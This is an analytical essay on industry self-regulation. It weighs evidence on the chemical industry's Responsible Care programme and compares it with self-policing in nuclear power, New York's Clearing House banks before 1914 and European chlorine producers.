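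These reasons are sensible but not conclusive. Companies that release many hazardous pollutants may also run more dangerous processes. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal, is on the federal list and kills within hours. The study controls for each plant's size, past inspections and how polluting it is, which removes part of the problem. If plants still differ greatly in danger after these adjustments, the instrument is invalid and the estimate could be too high or too low.

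With this correction, the estimated yearly accident rates at members' plants were as follows:

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% | −2.99 |
| Process-safety accidents and those involving breaches of the programme's codes | 6.70% | 0.95% | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10% | 0.50% | −0.60 |

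The published article reports the same figures for the first two rows, as reductions of 69.3% and 85.9%. If these figures are right, Responsible Care was one of the most effective safety measures the industry ever adopted. Members could hardly have produced these reductions by concealing accidents, because a death or the hospitalization of three workers is difficult to hide.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. Both reductions are significant only at the 10% level, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. The reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level. The model also predicts that without the programme, process-safety and code-related accidents would have been more common than all accidents together, which is impossible because they are a subset of all accidents (212 out of 304). Finger and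 Gamper-Rabindran estimated each row separately, and evidently at least one of the rates in the table's middle column is far off.

The reduction depends heavily on that column. Nobody can observe how often members would have had accidents without the programme, and the model's estimate for all accidents, 4.31%, is nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants.

The article's second method, *propensity score matching*, gives a more believable result. It pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that seemed about equally likely to belong to the programme, judging by recorded characteristics such as size. This puts the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which is nearly 30% of members' actual rate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the reduction at $180 million a year in avoided losses. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences between plants, but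 it doesn't require assuming that accidents would have been four times as common.

### A second look at the accident result

The strongest challenge is in the appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), which applies a very similar model to data from 1995 to 2010. Members had no significant reduction in accidents over the whole period. The estimate for 1995 to 2004 was an increase, though not a statistically significant one, and the estimate for 2005 to 2010 was a reduction, significant at the same 10% level as the original result.

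The instrument's relationship to membership also differed between the studies. In the original study, companies with a larger share of hazardous pollutants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In the new data they were less likely to belong, although the relationship was not statistically significant in two of the three periods. Li and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a company which already has to pay for pollution controls won't want the further costs of a voluntary programme. This is as plausible as the original argument that such a company can join cheaply. But an instrument is only convincing if we understand why it affects membership, and here the explanation seems to change with the sample.

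The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they share only the years 1995 to 2001, and Li and colleagues left out plants that moved into or out of the programme. In their 2014 draft, they suggest that Responsible Care may have reduced accidents only in its early years, or that other companies later caught up. Bhopal was still recent when the programme began, and in 1992 the government introduced process safety rules that applied to members and non-members. The programme quite possibly had an early benefit that faded as these rules took effect, but the evidence for this comes from one study with a doubtful instrument.

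### What outside certification added

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to work without penalties, and that well-informed outsiders should impose them. They compared Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's association, which had a government regulator behind it. Responsible Care took a step in this direction in 2005, when it began to require outside audits, and researchers could then test whether the audits made a difference.

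Both certification studies used a *difference-in-differences* comparison. They measured how members' performance changed after 2005 and subtracted the change among non-members over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that changed all chemical plants' performance equally, such as a new law or a recession. The method assumes that without certification the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

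Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), the article that the appendix accompanies, applied this to accidents at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect. The raw counts in their earlier draft, which used a larger sample, are consistent with this. Members' plants had about 3.2 accidents a year before 2005 and 3.8 afterwards, while other plants had 5.9 and 6.0.

But there were so few accidents that only a very large effect would have been detectable. In the draft, the plausible range for certification's effect ran from about 0.5 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year to about 0.6 more. Members averaged only 0.8, so certification could have prevented half of their accidents without the effect being statistically significant. The trade association also refused to say who its members had been, so Li and colleagues had to assume that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed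 in between. Members had known since 2002 that audits were coming and had until the end of 2007 to complete their first, so some may have improved before 2005 and others well after it. That would make any change in 2005 harder to detect.

Pollution is a better test than accidents, because plants release chemicals every year but rarely have a serious accident. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants over the same period and also found no discernible average effect. An earlier draft with the same title (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) found that emissions fell at both members' plants and other plants, but members' emissions stayed higher throughout and didn't fall any faster or slower relative to other plants' once certification began. A still earlier version seems to have found a benefit,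 since Li and colleagues cited such a finding in 2014, but the later versions don't support it.

This may be because the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but didn't require any particular level of emissions. A plant that polluted heavily could pass if its paperwork was good. The auditors were outsiders, as King and Lenox had recommended, but they were well informed only about management procedures.

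Certification of this kind may still work elsewhere. The American programme modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies in which plants certified to that standard cut pollution more than others, though a third study found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Companies generally choose ISO 14001 voluntarily, whereas members of Responsible Care had to accept certification or leave the association. Companies that volunteer for an audit may well already intend to improve.

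The data in both certification studies end in 2010, so we can't use them to judge whether audits contributed to the falling injury rates that the association has reported since 2017.

### Why safety might improve when pollution didn't

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran accept both of their findings, that members had fewer accidents and that they didn't pollute less. In their slides, they explain the difference by saying that companies have more to gain from preventing accidents than from polluting less. An accident destroys a company's property, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often reduce the danger just by being more attentive. Many toxic releases are legal and cost the company little, while reducing them may require redesigning the production process or buying expensive equipment.

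This fits the theory of free-riding. In the made-up industry of 20 firms, a precaution cost 3 and returned 2 to the firm that took it. If it had returned 2.9, an awkward question from another chief executive might have been enough to persuade the firm to take it. A cut in legal pollution that returned only 0.5 would need a real penalty behind it, and Responsible Care had none. The theory also fits Chen and colleagues' finding that companies cut their releases after a competitor faced a prominent lawsuit, presumably because they now expected pollution to cost them more.

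But if accidents are so costly, non-members have the same reason to prevent them, so it isn't obvious why members should do better. Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why certification had no effect. They reason that safety is in every plant's own interest, so members and non-members take about the same care. Since the argument can explain a 69% reduction and no reduction equally well, it does little to test either finding.

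Finger and Gamper-Rabindran must also assume that managers neglect safety even when it would be profitable, and that the programme corrects this. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which investigators blamed on cost-cutting and poor oversight by senior managers. In their account, the programme's signed yearly reports, safety self-audits and quarterly regional meetings of chief executives drew managers' attention to the danger.

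If neglect was the problem, the programme should have helped most with accidents that better management can prevent. The larger estimate for process-safety and code-related accidents fits this, but it comes from the row of the table with the impossible rate. Fatal accidents, which should alarm managers most, show no significant reduction. A better test would compare members whose executives attended the regional meetings with members whose executives didn't, or plants that carried out their safety audits with plants that didn't. Neither accident study had such data. Even if members did prevent many accidents, we can't tell from the plant records whether they did it by policing one another or by each paying more attention to its own plants.

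## Accounts from inside the chemical industry

Researchers have also asked people who ran Responsible Care, worked under it or advised it how members treated one another. These people say that members often tried to persuade and help each other, put much firmer pressure on suppliers and customers, and hardly ever punished fellow members. Most of them either helped to run the programme or wanted the government to do more, and few kept counts, so their accounts are better evidence of how the policing worked than of how much it achieved.

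### Reporting to other chief executives

In Canada, the pressure came mainly through six regional groups of chief executives, who met every three months to compare progress, admit difficulties and offer each other help. Brian Wastle, the Canadian association's vice president for Responsible Care, believed embarrassment was a real penalty. Moffet and colleagues cite his 1995 remark that executives hated admitting failure to their peers so much that only one member had ever withdrawn without meeting the minimum standards.

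The year before, the association had reported that companies with at least three years' membership had carried out about 98% of the code elements, but the companies were grading themselves. Such grading can be unreliable. In an Australian example that Gunningham came across, more than half the companies said they had an employee trained in Responsible Care, although Australia had no suitable training course.

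Gunningham interviewed over 40 people in Australia and about a third as many in the United States. He found some anecdotal evidence that executives shamed one another, but no evidence of what effect it had. The Australian association also wrote to companies that were behind, in letters that grew more formal and more moral in tone. He doubted that shame would work on small companies, which included many of the worst offenders and had little public image to lose.

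The American association could not easily shame its members at first. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a consultant added up the members' self-assessments, and only the consultant knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for carrying out all the codes, and decided to give the names of laggards to its Responsible Care committee. In June 2000 it decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on some aspects of their performance and send the ranking to all of them. King and Lenox's pollution data end in 1996, so they cover years when members could look up one another's emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory but not one another's progress on the codes.

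Peer pressure could also work against the programme's aims. An industry observer told Gunningham that people representing their firms in trade associations take the most cautious common position, whatever they think privately, because nothing is more powerful than peer pressure.

In Australia, this caution led companies to resist disclosure together. The government had proposed requiring employers to give workers standard safety information about hazardous substances. According to Gunningham's government sources, the chemical association persuaded officials to make this voluntary. It then offered to keep the information itself and release it, in confidence, only to poison centres, emergency services and safety authorities. Meanwhile, the association had adopted a Responsible Care code on the community's right to know.

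### Help for companies that fell behind

When the American board learned which members were lagging, its directors and staff urged them to do more. The Canadian association offered more practical help. It doubled its fees, employed two people full time on the programme and ran workshops on each code. Large companies showed smaller ones how to control emissions, despite some unease about helping competitors.

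Helping other firms is probably the cheapest way for a company to police them once it has solved the problem itself, since sharing a method costs much less than developing one. Help also removes a small firm's best excuse, that it doesn't know how to comply.

Association members and outsiders in Canada agreed that Responsible Care had helped spread emission cuts to all members, not just a few leaders. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of this fall to compulsory reporting, government programmes and legal targets. Responsible Care's effect is hard to separate from these influences because nearly all of Canada's chemical manufacturers belonged to the association, which left few comparable companies outside it.

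### Pressure on suppliers and customers

Chemical companies were much tougher on the firms they traded with. Dow audited new customers before supplying them with hazardous materials, and it regularly sent teams to inspect how its distributors handled, moved and stored chemicals. Large manufacturers usually first offered a customer advice. If the customer still fell short after a reasonable time, they suspended sales and could eventually drop it.

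This was common well beyond Dow. In 1995 Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld studied 16 medium-sized members of the American programme, publishing their findings in 2000. Nash recounts that all 16 had set up audits of the firms that carried their chemicals, and that a handful had stopped using distributors that didn't meet their standards.

The distributors responded by policing themselves. Their American association launched its own code in 1991, and by the late 1990s many members were tired of a separate inspection from every supplier. In 1998 the members voted for compulsory visits by a single outside auditor, and the association expelled nine companies that refused. By April 2000 the auditor had made more than 120 visits and ordered three companies to correct problems and pay for another visit. Eighteen manufacturers also paid for a further check on distributors of especially dangerous chemicals.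 This check covered how staff actually unloaded trucks, while the standard audit covered whether the distributor had a written procedure for it.

A distributor that loses its suppliers may have nothing to sell, while a manufacturer that leaves its trade association can carry on making chemicals. Each manufacturer can also choose its own business partners without joining the kind of boycott that antitrust law forbids. But manufacturers had private reasons to police their distributors. Dow found that looking after its products once they left the factory helped sales, reduced its legal liability and lowered its insurance premiums, so some of this policing would probably have happened even if the companies hadn't shared a reputation.

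It also had gaps. A manufacturer might hesitate to drop a cheap supplier unless its competitors did the same, and Moffet and colleagues note that it is awkward to reward a salesperson for not making a sale. Gunningham thought large manufacturers were immune to this pressure. That changed a little in 1999, when Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

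### Public advisory panels

Panels of outsiders had more influence over the rules than over the companies. The Canadian panel recommended outside verification and stronger rights to information, and the association adopted both, but nothing obliged member companies to act on the panel's advice. Gunningham writes that the Australian industry had not yet rejected its panel's views, though he mentions an exception in his notes: the association left out of its code a proposal for companies and local communities to audit safety systems together.

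Partridge, a philosopher who spent seven years on the American panel, gives the fullest account of it in *Corporate Self-Regulation*. He recalls that when he joined in 1994 it met four times a year, usually for three days, and that it later met three times a year for two days. The association chose the members, the speakers and the agenda, and the panel had no research budget of its own. Plant managers led the tours of the plants. Partridge was still impressed by the plants and by several senior executives, whom the panel thought more committed than the association's officers.

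Every year the panel complained most about lobbying. Members were particularly disturbed by reports that industry officials had met privately with Republican leaders in Congress and practically written the Republicans' revision of the Clean Water Act. The association published the panel's yearly letters, but Partridge describes no change in its lobbying. Over time, the association consulted the panel less about work in progress and more often presented it with settled policy.

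Partridge learned by phone in December 2000 that the association was abolishing the panel, a few days after the Supreme Court decided the presidential election in George W. Bush's favour. He suspects that the industry no longer felt it needed critics once it expected a friendlier government, but his only evidence is the timing. He also suggests, more convincingly, that the executives who had started Responsible Care were retiring and that their successors cared more about profit and politics. The panel had also just ridiculed the association's new name and slogan. At the last meeting, the association's president said he was disappointed that, after seven years, Partridge was still not convinced that the industry could regulate itself.

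### Outside verification in Canada and the United States

The Canadian association began sending verification teams to its members in 1994. In one early trial, a professional auditor, an environmentalist and two industry volunteers spent a week reviewing the agricultural chemicals businesses of two companies. They started by asking the chief executive how he knew his company was following the codes, then checked his answer with successively lower levels of management. They examined about a fifth of the code elements in depth and checked the others quickly.

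In the final version, each team included industry experts, a representative of the national advisory panel and someone from the local community. The team interviewed suppliers, customers and neighbours as well as staff, and later teams returned every three years. The association, since renamed the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada (CIAC), later said that professional auditors carried out the visits. According to CIAC (2011), the auditors also asked whether the company's commitment guided its decisions. CIAC's *2018 Responsible Care Report* (2019) notes that the association publishes every report on its website.

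From 1994, American members could ask for a similar review, but by July 2000 about half hadn't had one, and the association had only those companies' own accounts. For the reviews, the association hired a consulting firm, which put together a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the community. The company under review owned the report and decided who could see it.

The main differences were that the Canadians made verification compulsory and eventually public. In both countries, the teams mainly checked whether a company had sensible management systems, rather than how much it polluted or how often it had accidents. Moffet and colleagues call some of the Canadian criteria vague and subjective, and add that the teams weren't fully independent.

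Company officials reported that community members left the Canadian visits deeply impressed. But in a 1999 survey for the association, the wider public still thought the industry did no better than a fair job of limiting risks to health and the environment.

### Whether anyone was expelled

All the associations could expel members, at least on paper. They used this power very differently:

| Association | Action against members that fell short | Recorded result |
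|---|---|---|
| Canadian manufacturers | Asked one to leave over its public outreach | It left |
| American manufacturers | Named laggards to a board committee from 1996 | No expulsions, by the association's account; some companies reportedly resigned under pressure |
| American distributors | Suspended several in 1992; ended three memberships in 1995 and nine after the 1998 vote | The suspended companies complied and rejoined |
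| Australian manufacturers | Sent increasingly stern letters | No known expulsion by 1994 |

The Canadian company's offence was neglecting its neighbours, not an accident or a spill. Members that broke the law weren't automatically expelled. In 1995 Tioxide, a member, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws. The association's policy was to treat such cases as warning signs and judge each on its merits. Its officials admitted to Moffet and colleagues that keeping an offender damaged the programme's credibility, but expelling one meant losing any influence over a company whose accidents would still hurt the other members.

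The American association put more pressure on laggards from 1996. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, says that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's criticism, then changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that didn't comply. There is no record that the association expelled anyone, but the companies reported to have resigned may in effect have been expelled. If so, the membership improved without the public learning which companies had fallen short.

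The American Chemistry Council later defended members whose conduct outsiders wanted it to punish. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that in 2012, 21 state legislators asked the council to expel three makers of flame retardants for unethical behaviour. *The Chemical Industry Can't Be Straight With Us*, by the campaign group Safer States, quotes the council president's reply. He denied that the council lobbied state legislatures for the companies on this subject, or had any connection with Citizens for Fire Safety, a group involved in the dispute. The Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says* reports that a council spokeswoman later acknowledged that the council had supported the companies and talked to the group, but still denied that it had supported the group.

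In September 2015, an analyst at a Washington non-profit wrote to ask whether the council ever sanctioned members that repeatedly broke safety or environmental laws (Gumm, 2015). He had found nothing about such sanctions on the programme's website. The council may have acted privately, as the distributors' association does when it withholds the names of companies it has removed. But a private penalty can't reassure the public, and it deters other members only if they hear about it.

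### The same codes in different companies

Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld sorted the 16 companies they studied by what Responsible Care had changed. "Drifters" mostly wrote down what they were already doing. "Promoters" used the programme to advertise a good environmental record. "Adopters" improved their practices and involved product managers, designers and marketing staff as well as environmental specialists. "Leaders" thought they were already good, but their senior managers took charge of the programme and spent heavily to go further.

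A company could fall into the first group because it was complacent or because it already did most of what the codes required. Its self-assessment might look the same in either case, which is one reason the association's percentages are a poor measure of the programme's effect.

Companies could also be divided internally. Around 1990 the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman told chemical executives that everyone he met in the industry blamed someone else in the industry for blocking change. Junior staff said their supervisors stopped them when they took the new policies seriously, while head offices complained that plant staff were unwilling to change. In a 1995 survey by the American association, 35% of the industry's employees didn't know what Responsible Care was. A chief executive might sincerely report progress to his peers when it had hardly reached the people running his plants.

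Almost all 16 companies had, however, started working more with local communities, which many interviewees saw as the whole point of the programme, and demanding more of their distributors. Neither change would directly affect a plant's reported emissions, so King and Lenox could find no faster cuts in pollution even though managers were right that the programme had changed how they worked.

Interviews can't establish whether membership in Responsible Care made companies pollute less, which is the question the pollution studies addressed. A manager may remember installing a new filter because of the programme, without knowing that a competitor outside it installed the same filter that year. We need figures from both companies to make the comparison. But the figures wouldn't show whether a member improved because of an embarrassing meeting, a neighbour's question or a customer's threat to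 buy elsewhere.

### Shared norms or public relations

Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about the programme's purpose. Rees (1997), in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, saw a community of companies forming its own norms. The Canadian meetings and the help for smaller firms fit this description well. But the norms seem to have depended heavily on particular people. Moffet and colleagues think a few chief executives and the association's president were the main reason the programme began in Canada, and Partridge thought the American one declined as its founders retired.

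Givel (2007) was much less charitable, and read confidential industry documents as showing a publicity effort to avoid regulation. Other documents support part of this. Those quoted by EWG, an environmental campaign group, show that the American association tested every aspect of the programme on the public before unveiling it in 1990. The association stressed a "commitment to improve performance" because polls and focus groups had shown that this was its strongest message. Gunningham adds that the association first ran Responsible Care from its public relations department, and moved the programme only when it realised how damaging this looked.

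These papers are good evidence of why the association chose its words, but they don't show that the commitment was false. Companies that meant to improve would also want to know how to tell people about it. Some executives had concluded that advertising wouldn't get them out of trouble, and Sandman advised them to say openly that they were changing because they had to. The lobbying is stronger evidence for Givel's view, because members kept resisting new rules after promising to listen to the public.

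The industry's defenders have partly answered such criticism by denying that Responsible Care was ever meant to regulate anyone. Wastle said that his association did not intend to take over the government's job of auditing and disciplining companies. He saw the programme as an ethical commitment, driven by peer pressure and pride. Gunningham observes that trade associations don't stress this when they argue that government regulation is unnecessary.

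The American Chemistry Council now gives a different answer, pointing to outside audits, published performance figures and a worker safety rate three times better than the chemical industry's overall. The safety comparison doesn't adjust for differences in size and products between its members and other chemical companies.

Gunningham, who published the study as a journal article in 1995, didn't think companies' intentions were the main problem. Some companies would free-ride whatever the others did. Others were willing to do their share, but only if they could be sure that competitors would too, and self-assessment didn't give them that assurance. But tougher rules might drive companies out of the programme. The Australian association for makers of speciality chemicals, which represented many smaller firms, had already withdrawn, partly because of the cost and partly because it feared having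 to reveal trade secrets.

Gunningham proposed giving outsiders real power over the programme. An independent body would run it instead of the trade association, and auditors and local communities would check what companies did. The government would set minimum standards for every company and treat those outside the programme at least as strictly as members, so that no company gained by leaving. The nuclear industry's association came closer to policing its own members, but he thought it could do so because it had few members, all of whom knew that one disaster might close the whole industry.

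His proposal that the government stop regularly inspecting participating companies and concentrate on the rest looks risky in light of later evidence, even though the government would still review members' audits and any complaints against them. Li and Khanna later found that American members got fewer planned safety inspections, yet the pollution studies found no sign that members were cleaner. If audits check only management systems, inspectors who rely on them could stay away from some of the dirtiest plants.

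## Other industries bound by a shared reputation

Gunningham thinks the American nuclear industry came closer to policing its own members than the chemical companies did. New York's banks in the nineteenth century and Europe's chlorine producers in the late twentieth also tried to protect a shared reputation. Comparing these industries with the chemical companies helps separate the effect of a shared danger alone from the added effect of inspections and penalties.

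### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The share prices of other electric utilities fell, and the companies that ran nuclear plants feared that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear operator joined.

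*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) was the first detailed account of what followed. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, it describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and the institute as a powerful force for change. Like the interviews about Responsible Care, these interviews are weaker evidence of how much safer the plants became.

The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to evaluate each plant. They compare what they see with written objectives, such as that managers should watch daily work and correct it, and check whether earlier teams found the same faults. They present their findings to the company's top executives at an "exit meeting". The institute also grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. After a poor grade, it schedules the next evaluation sooner and adds shorter visits to check progress.

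At a yearly meeting, the institute's president shows the chief executives one another's grades, but the public doesn't see them. Secrecy may make staff more candid with inspectors, but it also preserves the shared reputation, because outsiders can't use the grades to tell good plants from bad ones.

### The institute against Philadelphia Electric

The institute's dealings with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, are well documented and show how far the institute would go against a member, and how long it took. In January 1988 the company's chief operating officer, Austin, sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, a letter that the institute's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's directors (Austin 1988). Pate had marked the letter private and confidential, and it set out what the institute had been telling the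 company since 1984.

In December 1984 an evaluation team found clear evidence of declining performance. A year later the next team found the same problems, and the plant received a grade of 5. Management was so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 a smaller team found more trouble with the operators, and Pate met privately with the two top executives. By then the regulator was also complaining about the company's defensive attitude. An evaluation in October found some improvement, so the institute raised the grade to 4. In November the regulator's chairman met privately with the chief executive.

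On 31 March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired a few months earlier to make the operators more professional. They had first told the company's managers, without result. Staff later told the company's own investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

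Pate's chronology doesn't mention any institute evaluation that discovered this, and the plant's grade had improved in the last evaluation before the shutdown. The evaluation teams were right that supervision was poor, but operators probably stayed awake when they knew inspectors were in the building.

The institute became much tougher after the plant closed. At the company's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The panel told senior executives that they were failing to accept responsibility. When the company refused to let the institute see its internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and the company let one of his managers read the documents at headquarters. In September 1987 the institute gave the plant another 5.

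Pate then bypassed the executives and told the directors that the trouble began at headquarters. He said operators would conclude that the company had made scapegoats of them, because nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to the plant's co-owners, the regulator and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer belongs to the utilities it covers, and it had required access to the institute's evaluation reports as a condition of insurance.

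Austin told the regulator that management accepted full responsibility. By then, the company had hired 29 people from outside and put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site. Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, left the company that year.

So the industry did act against one of its own members, openly enough to endanger the careers of the people running that company. But its private pressure had failed for more than two years before the shutdown, and so had the regulator's. The company changed after the shutdown order, which was costing it an extra $5 million a month for replacement electricity, according to the campaign group TMIA.

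The institute probably helped most by working out what had to change. Philadelphia Electric had argued that its other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well, so only Peach Bottom could be at fault. Pate replied that new plants belonging to experienced utilities always did well, because companies staffed them with their best people. He thought Limerick was the exception and Peach Bottom showed what headquarters was really like. The institute was well placed to make that comparison because it inspected every utility's plants.

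The institute and the regulator sometimes wanted different things. The company had added layers of independent checkers in response to the regulator's criticism, and Pate thought there were now so many that they would undermine the new managers. Still, each made the other more effective. Yue and Ingram call this arrangement a hybrid, in which the industry's body sponsors the standards and the government enforces them.

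The institute can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither the institute nor the regulator had caught the corrosion, which had gone on for years. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, which is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the institute. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and because every operator belongs to the institute, there are no non-member plants for comparison.

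### The New York Clearing House

New York's banks policed one another for decades with very little government backing. Until 1914 the country had no central bank to help them through a panic. Ordinary depositors couldn't judge a bank's health, so when one bank failed they rushed to withdraw their money from others. Even a sound bank could then fail if it had to sell its assets in a hurry to pay them. Bankers depended on one another's reputations at least as much as chemical companies do, and when one bank failed, others suffered losses within days.

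Fifty-two banks founded the New York Clearing House Association in 1853, originally as a central place to settle the cheques drawn on one another. Yue and Ingram think starting with this modest task helped, because the bankers were used to working together before they tried to regulate anyone.

The association first dealt with panics by pooling its members' reserves. This was unpopular, since careful banks got nothing for contributing while reckless ones could take bigger risks at the others' expense. From the 1870s it relied on *loan certificates* instead. A member that was short of cash borrowed certificates and used them to pay other members, which left its cash free for depositors. The borrower paid the lending banks 6 to 10% interest, which gave banks with ample reserves a reason to share them and discouraged weak ones from borrowing more than they needed. If a borrower failed, all the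 members bore the loss in proportion to their capital (Yue, Luo and Ingram, 2013, *The Failure of Private Regulation*).

Each member therefore had both its money and its reputation at stake in the others' soundness. The association required high reserves and a weekly report on each bank's condition, and it could audit a member's books at any time, for example after a rumour. It suspended or expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Expulsion was a serious threat because it cut a bank off from emergency loans just when it might need them.

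These rules met several of Ostrom's conditions for successful self-government, including a clear boundary and monitors who were themselves users. Having only 50 to 60 members, nearly all in Manhattan, also helped. The members knew how to value one another's assets, and a banker who let the others down would meet them again socially.

Yue and Ingram, in an earlier study with Luo, found that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, after correcting for the possibility that sounder banks were more likely to join. Other Manhattan banks benefited as well. Manhattan banks as a whole failed less often than before the association existed, and no more often than under the government regulation that followed it. The comparison with earlier years is less convincing, because some of the improvement may be due to changes in the law. Banking law was very lax in those years, and in 1863 Congress created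 a class of national banks with stricter reserve requirements.

### The panic of 1907

The association protected only its members, and by the 1890s they were competing with trust companies, which were founded to manage rich people's money but had begun to take deposits like banks. Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, put the trust companies' cash reserves at about 5% of deposits, compared with 25% at national banks. Trust companies were important lenders to stockbrokers, and the association didn't admit them.

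In October 1907 two speculators, Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse, lost heavily in an attempt to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks linked to the two men. The association examined the banks that were its members, such as Mercantile National, and announced that they were solvent. It also forced out their managers, including Heinze and Morse, and offered the banks loans. The runs on these banks stopped, because depositors now knew that the men who had disgraced them were gone and that the association had seen their books and was prepared to lend to them.

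Knickerbocker Trust had no such protection. Its depositors began to withdraw their money when it became known that its president was an associate of Morse. On 21 October another bank asked the association to lend to Knickerbocker, but the association refused because it reserved its resources for members. The financier J. P. Morgan sent a banker to examine the trust's books, but the banker didn't have time to establish whether it was solvent, so Morgan refused too. Knickerbocker suspended payments on 22 October, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million.

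Runs then spread to other trust companies. In another study, *The Panic of 1907*, Frydman and Hilt found that this was partly because depositors wrongly feared that their own trust companies were caught up in the scandal. Morgan and the association's banks soon changed their minds and sent aid to the next company in trouble, but its depositors kept withdrawing money for two more weeks.

According to American Heritage, Morgan had a partner try to persuade the trust companies' presidents to organise their own defence, but none would call a meeting for fear that people would suspect his own company of being weak. The collective penalty was growing by the day, and it kept the companies from cooperating because whichever company proposed it first would seem likely to fail next.

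The association's refusal made sense as a way to discourage free riders. Trust companies had kept small reserves, had never submitted to its inspections and had competed with its members for deposits. If it had lent to them on members' terms, every bank would have learned that it could avoid the association's rules and still be rescued. Trust companies lost more than 36% of their deposits between August and December, while deposits at New York's national banks rose, so members gained some business from their rivals' trouble. But the damage also reached the association's own banks, which had to restrict withdrawals of cash on 26 October. According to Moen and Tallman, American industrial output fell by 17% in 1908.

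Yue and colleagues trace the problem to the large banks that came to control the association. The association raised the minimum capital for admission tenfold, and the share of the market's banks that belonged fell from 90% in 1853 to less than 40% by 1907. They found that banks left outside were allowed to fail in panics, and that the failures then spread to members. This account is much gloomier than Yue and Ingram's, but the two are compatible, because inspection could make members safer while excluding other banks left a growing part of the market uninspected. After the panic, the bankers had a harder time arguing that they could regulate the market alone, and the Federal Reserve took over in 1914.

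### Chlorine and the weakest link

The clearing house could shut out the trust companies, but it couldn't make depositors ignore them. Fauchart and Cowan study this sort of dependence among European chlorine companies, which tried to restore their reputation after accusations that they were unsafe, and combine the case with a model of how companies produce a reputation. If reputation is a weak-link good, as they argue, it is limited by the company that contributes least, so the collective effort has to reach every member.

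A made-up example shows why the worst member matters so much. Suppose 40 producers would each gain 30 from a good reputation, which the industry has only if all 40 are careful. Being careful costs 39 of them 20 each. The last has old equipment and would have to spend 35, so it won't be careful. The others know this, so they won't be careful either, because their money would be wasted.

A subsidy of a little over 5 would persuade the laggard to take the precaution. Each of the other 39 firms gains 10 if it does, so any one of them could pay the whole subsidy and still benefit. If all 39 share the bill, each pays about 0.13. Weakest-link reputation makes helping far more attractive than it was in the earlier industry of 20 firms, where each accident did separate damage. There, a firm gained only 0.2 from a rival's precaution and had no reason to pay for it.

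The other companies could also expel the laggard and save the subsidy. But expulsion achieves nothing if the public still counts the laggard as part of the industry, and the subsidy costs so little that they should pay it unless they are almost 99% sure the public will see the expelled company as separate. This assumes that they learn how the public reacts before spending anything on care, and that they can't go back to helping a company they have expelled. Expulsion looks better if the laggard costs more to help, or if it takes the money and stays careless.

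Mistrust is a greater danger in this example than ordinary free-riding, since a producer that skips its own precaution loses the whole benefit. A producer that spends 20 to gain 30 needs a better than two-thirds chance that all 39 others are careful. If each of them is independently 99% reliable, that chance is about 68%, just enough. If each is 98% reliable, it falls to about 45%, and a sensible producer skips the precaution. Inspection is therefore valuable even when nearly every company behaves well, because it lets careful companies trust that their spending isn't wasted.

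According to Euro Chlor's *Chlor-alkali Industry Review 2018-2019* (2020), chlorine producers in several western European countries set up a joint office in the 1950s, and it expanded into the present association, Euro Chlor, in 1989. At the time, environmental groups were attacking chlorine as "the Devil's element". In 2001 all of Euro Chlor's western European producers agreed on a common strategy based on six voluntary commitments.

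The members kept to it unevenly. In Euro Chlor's *Chlorine Industry Review 2009-2010* (2010), Alistair Steel accepted that progress towards the 2010 goals had slowed, but noted that companies in the top quarter had held their position. If the weakest-link theory is right, the companies at the bottom mattered more, because the public's opinion of the industry would depend on them.

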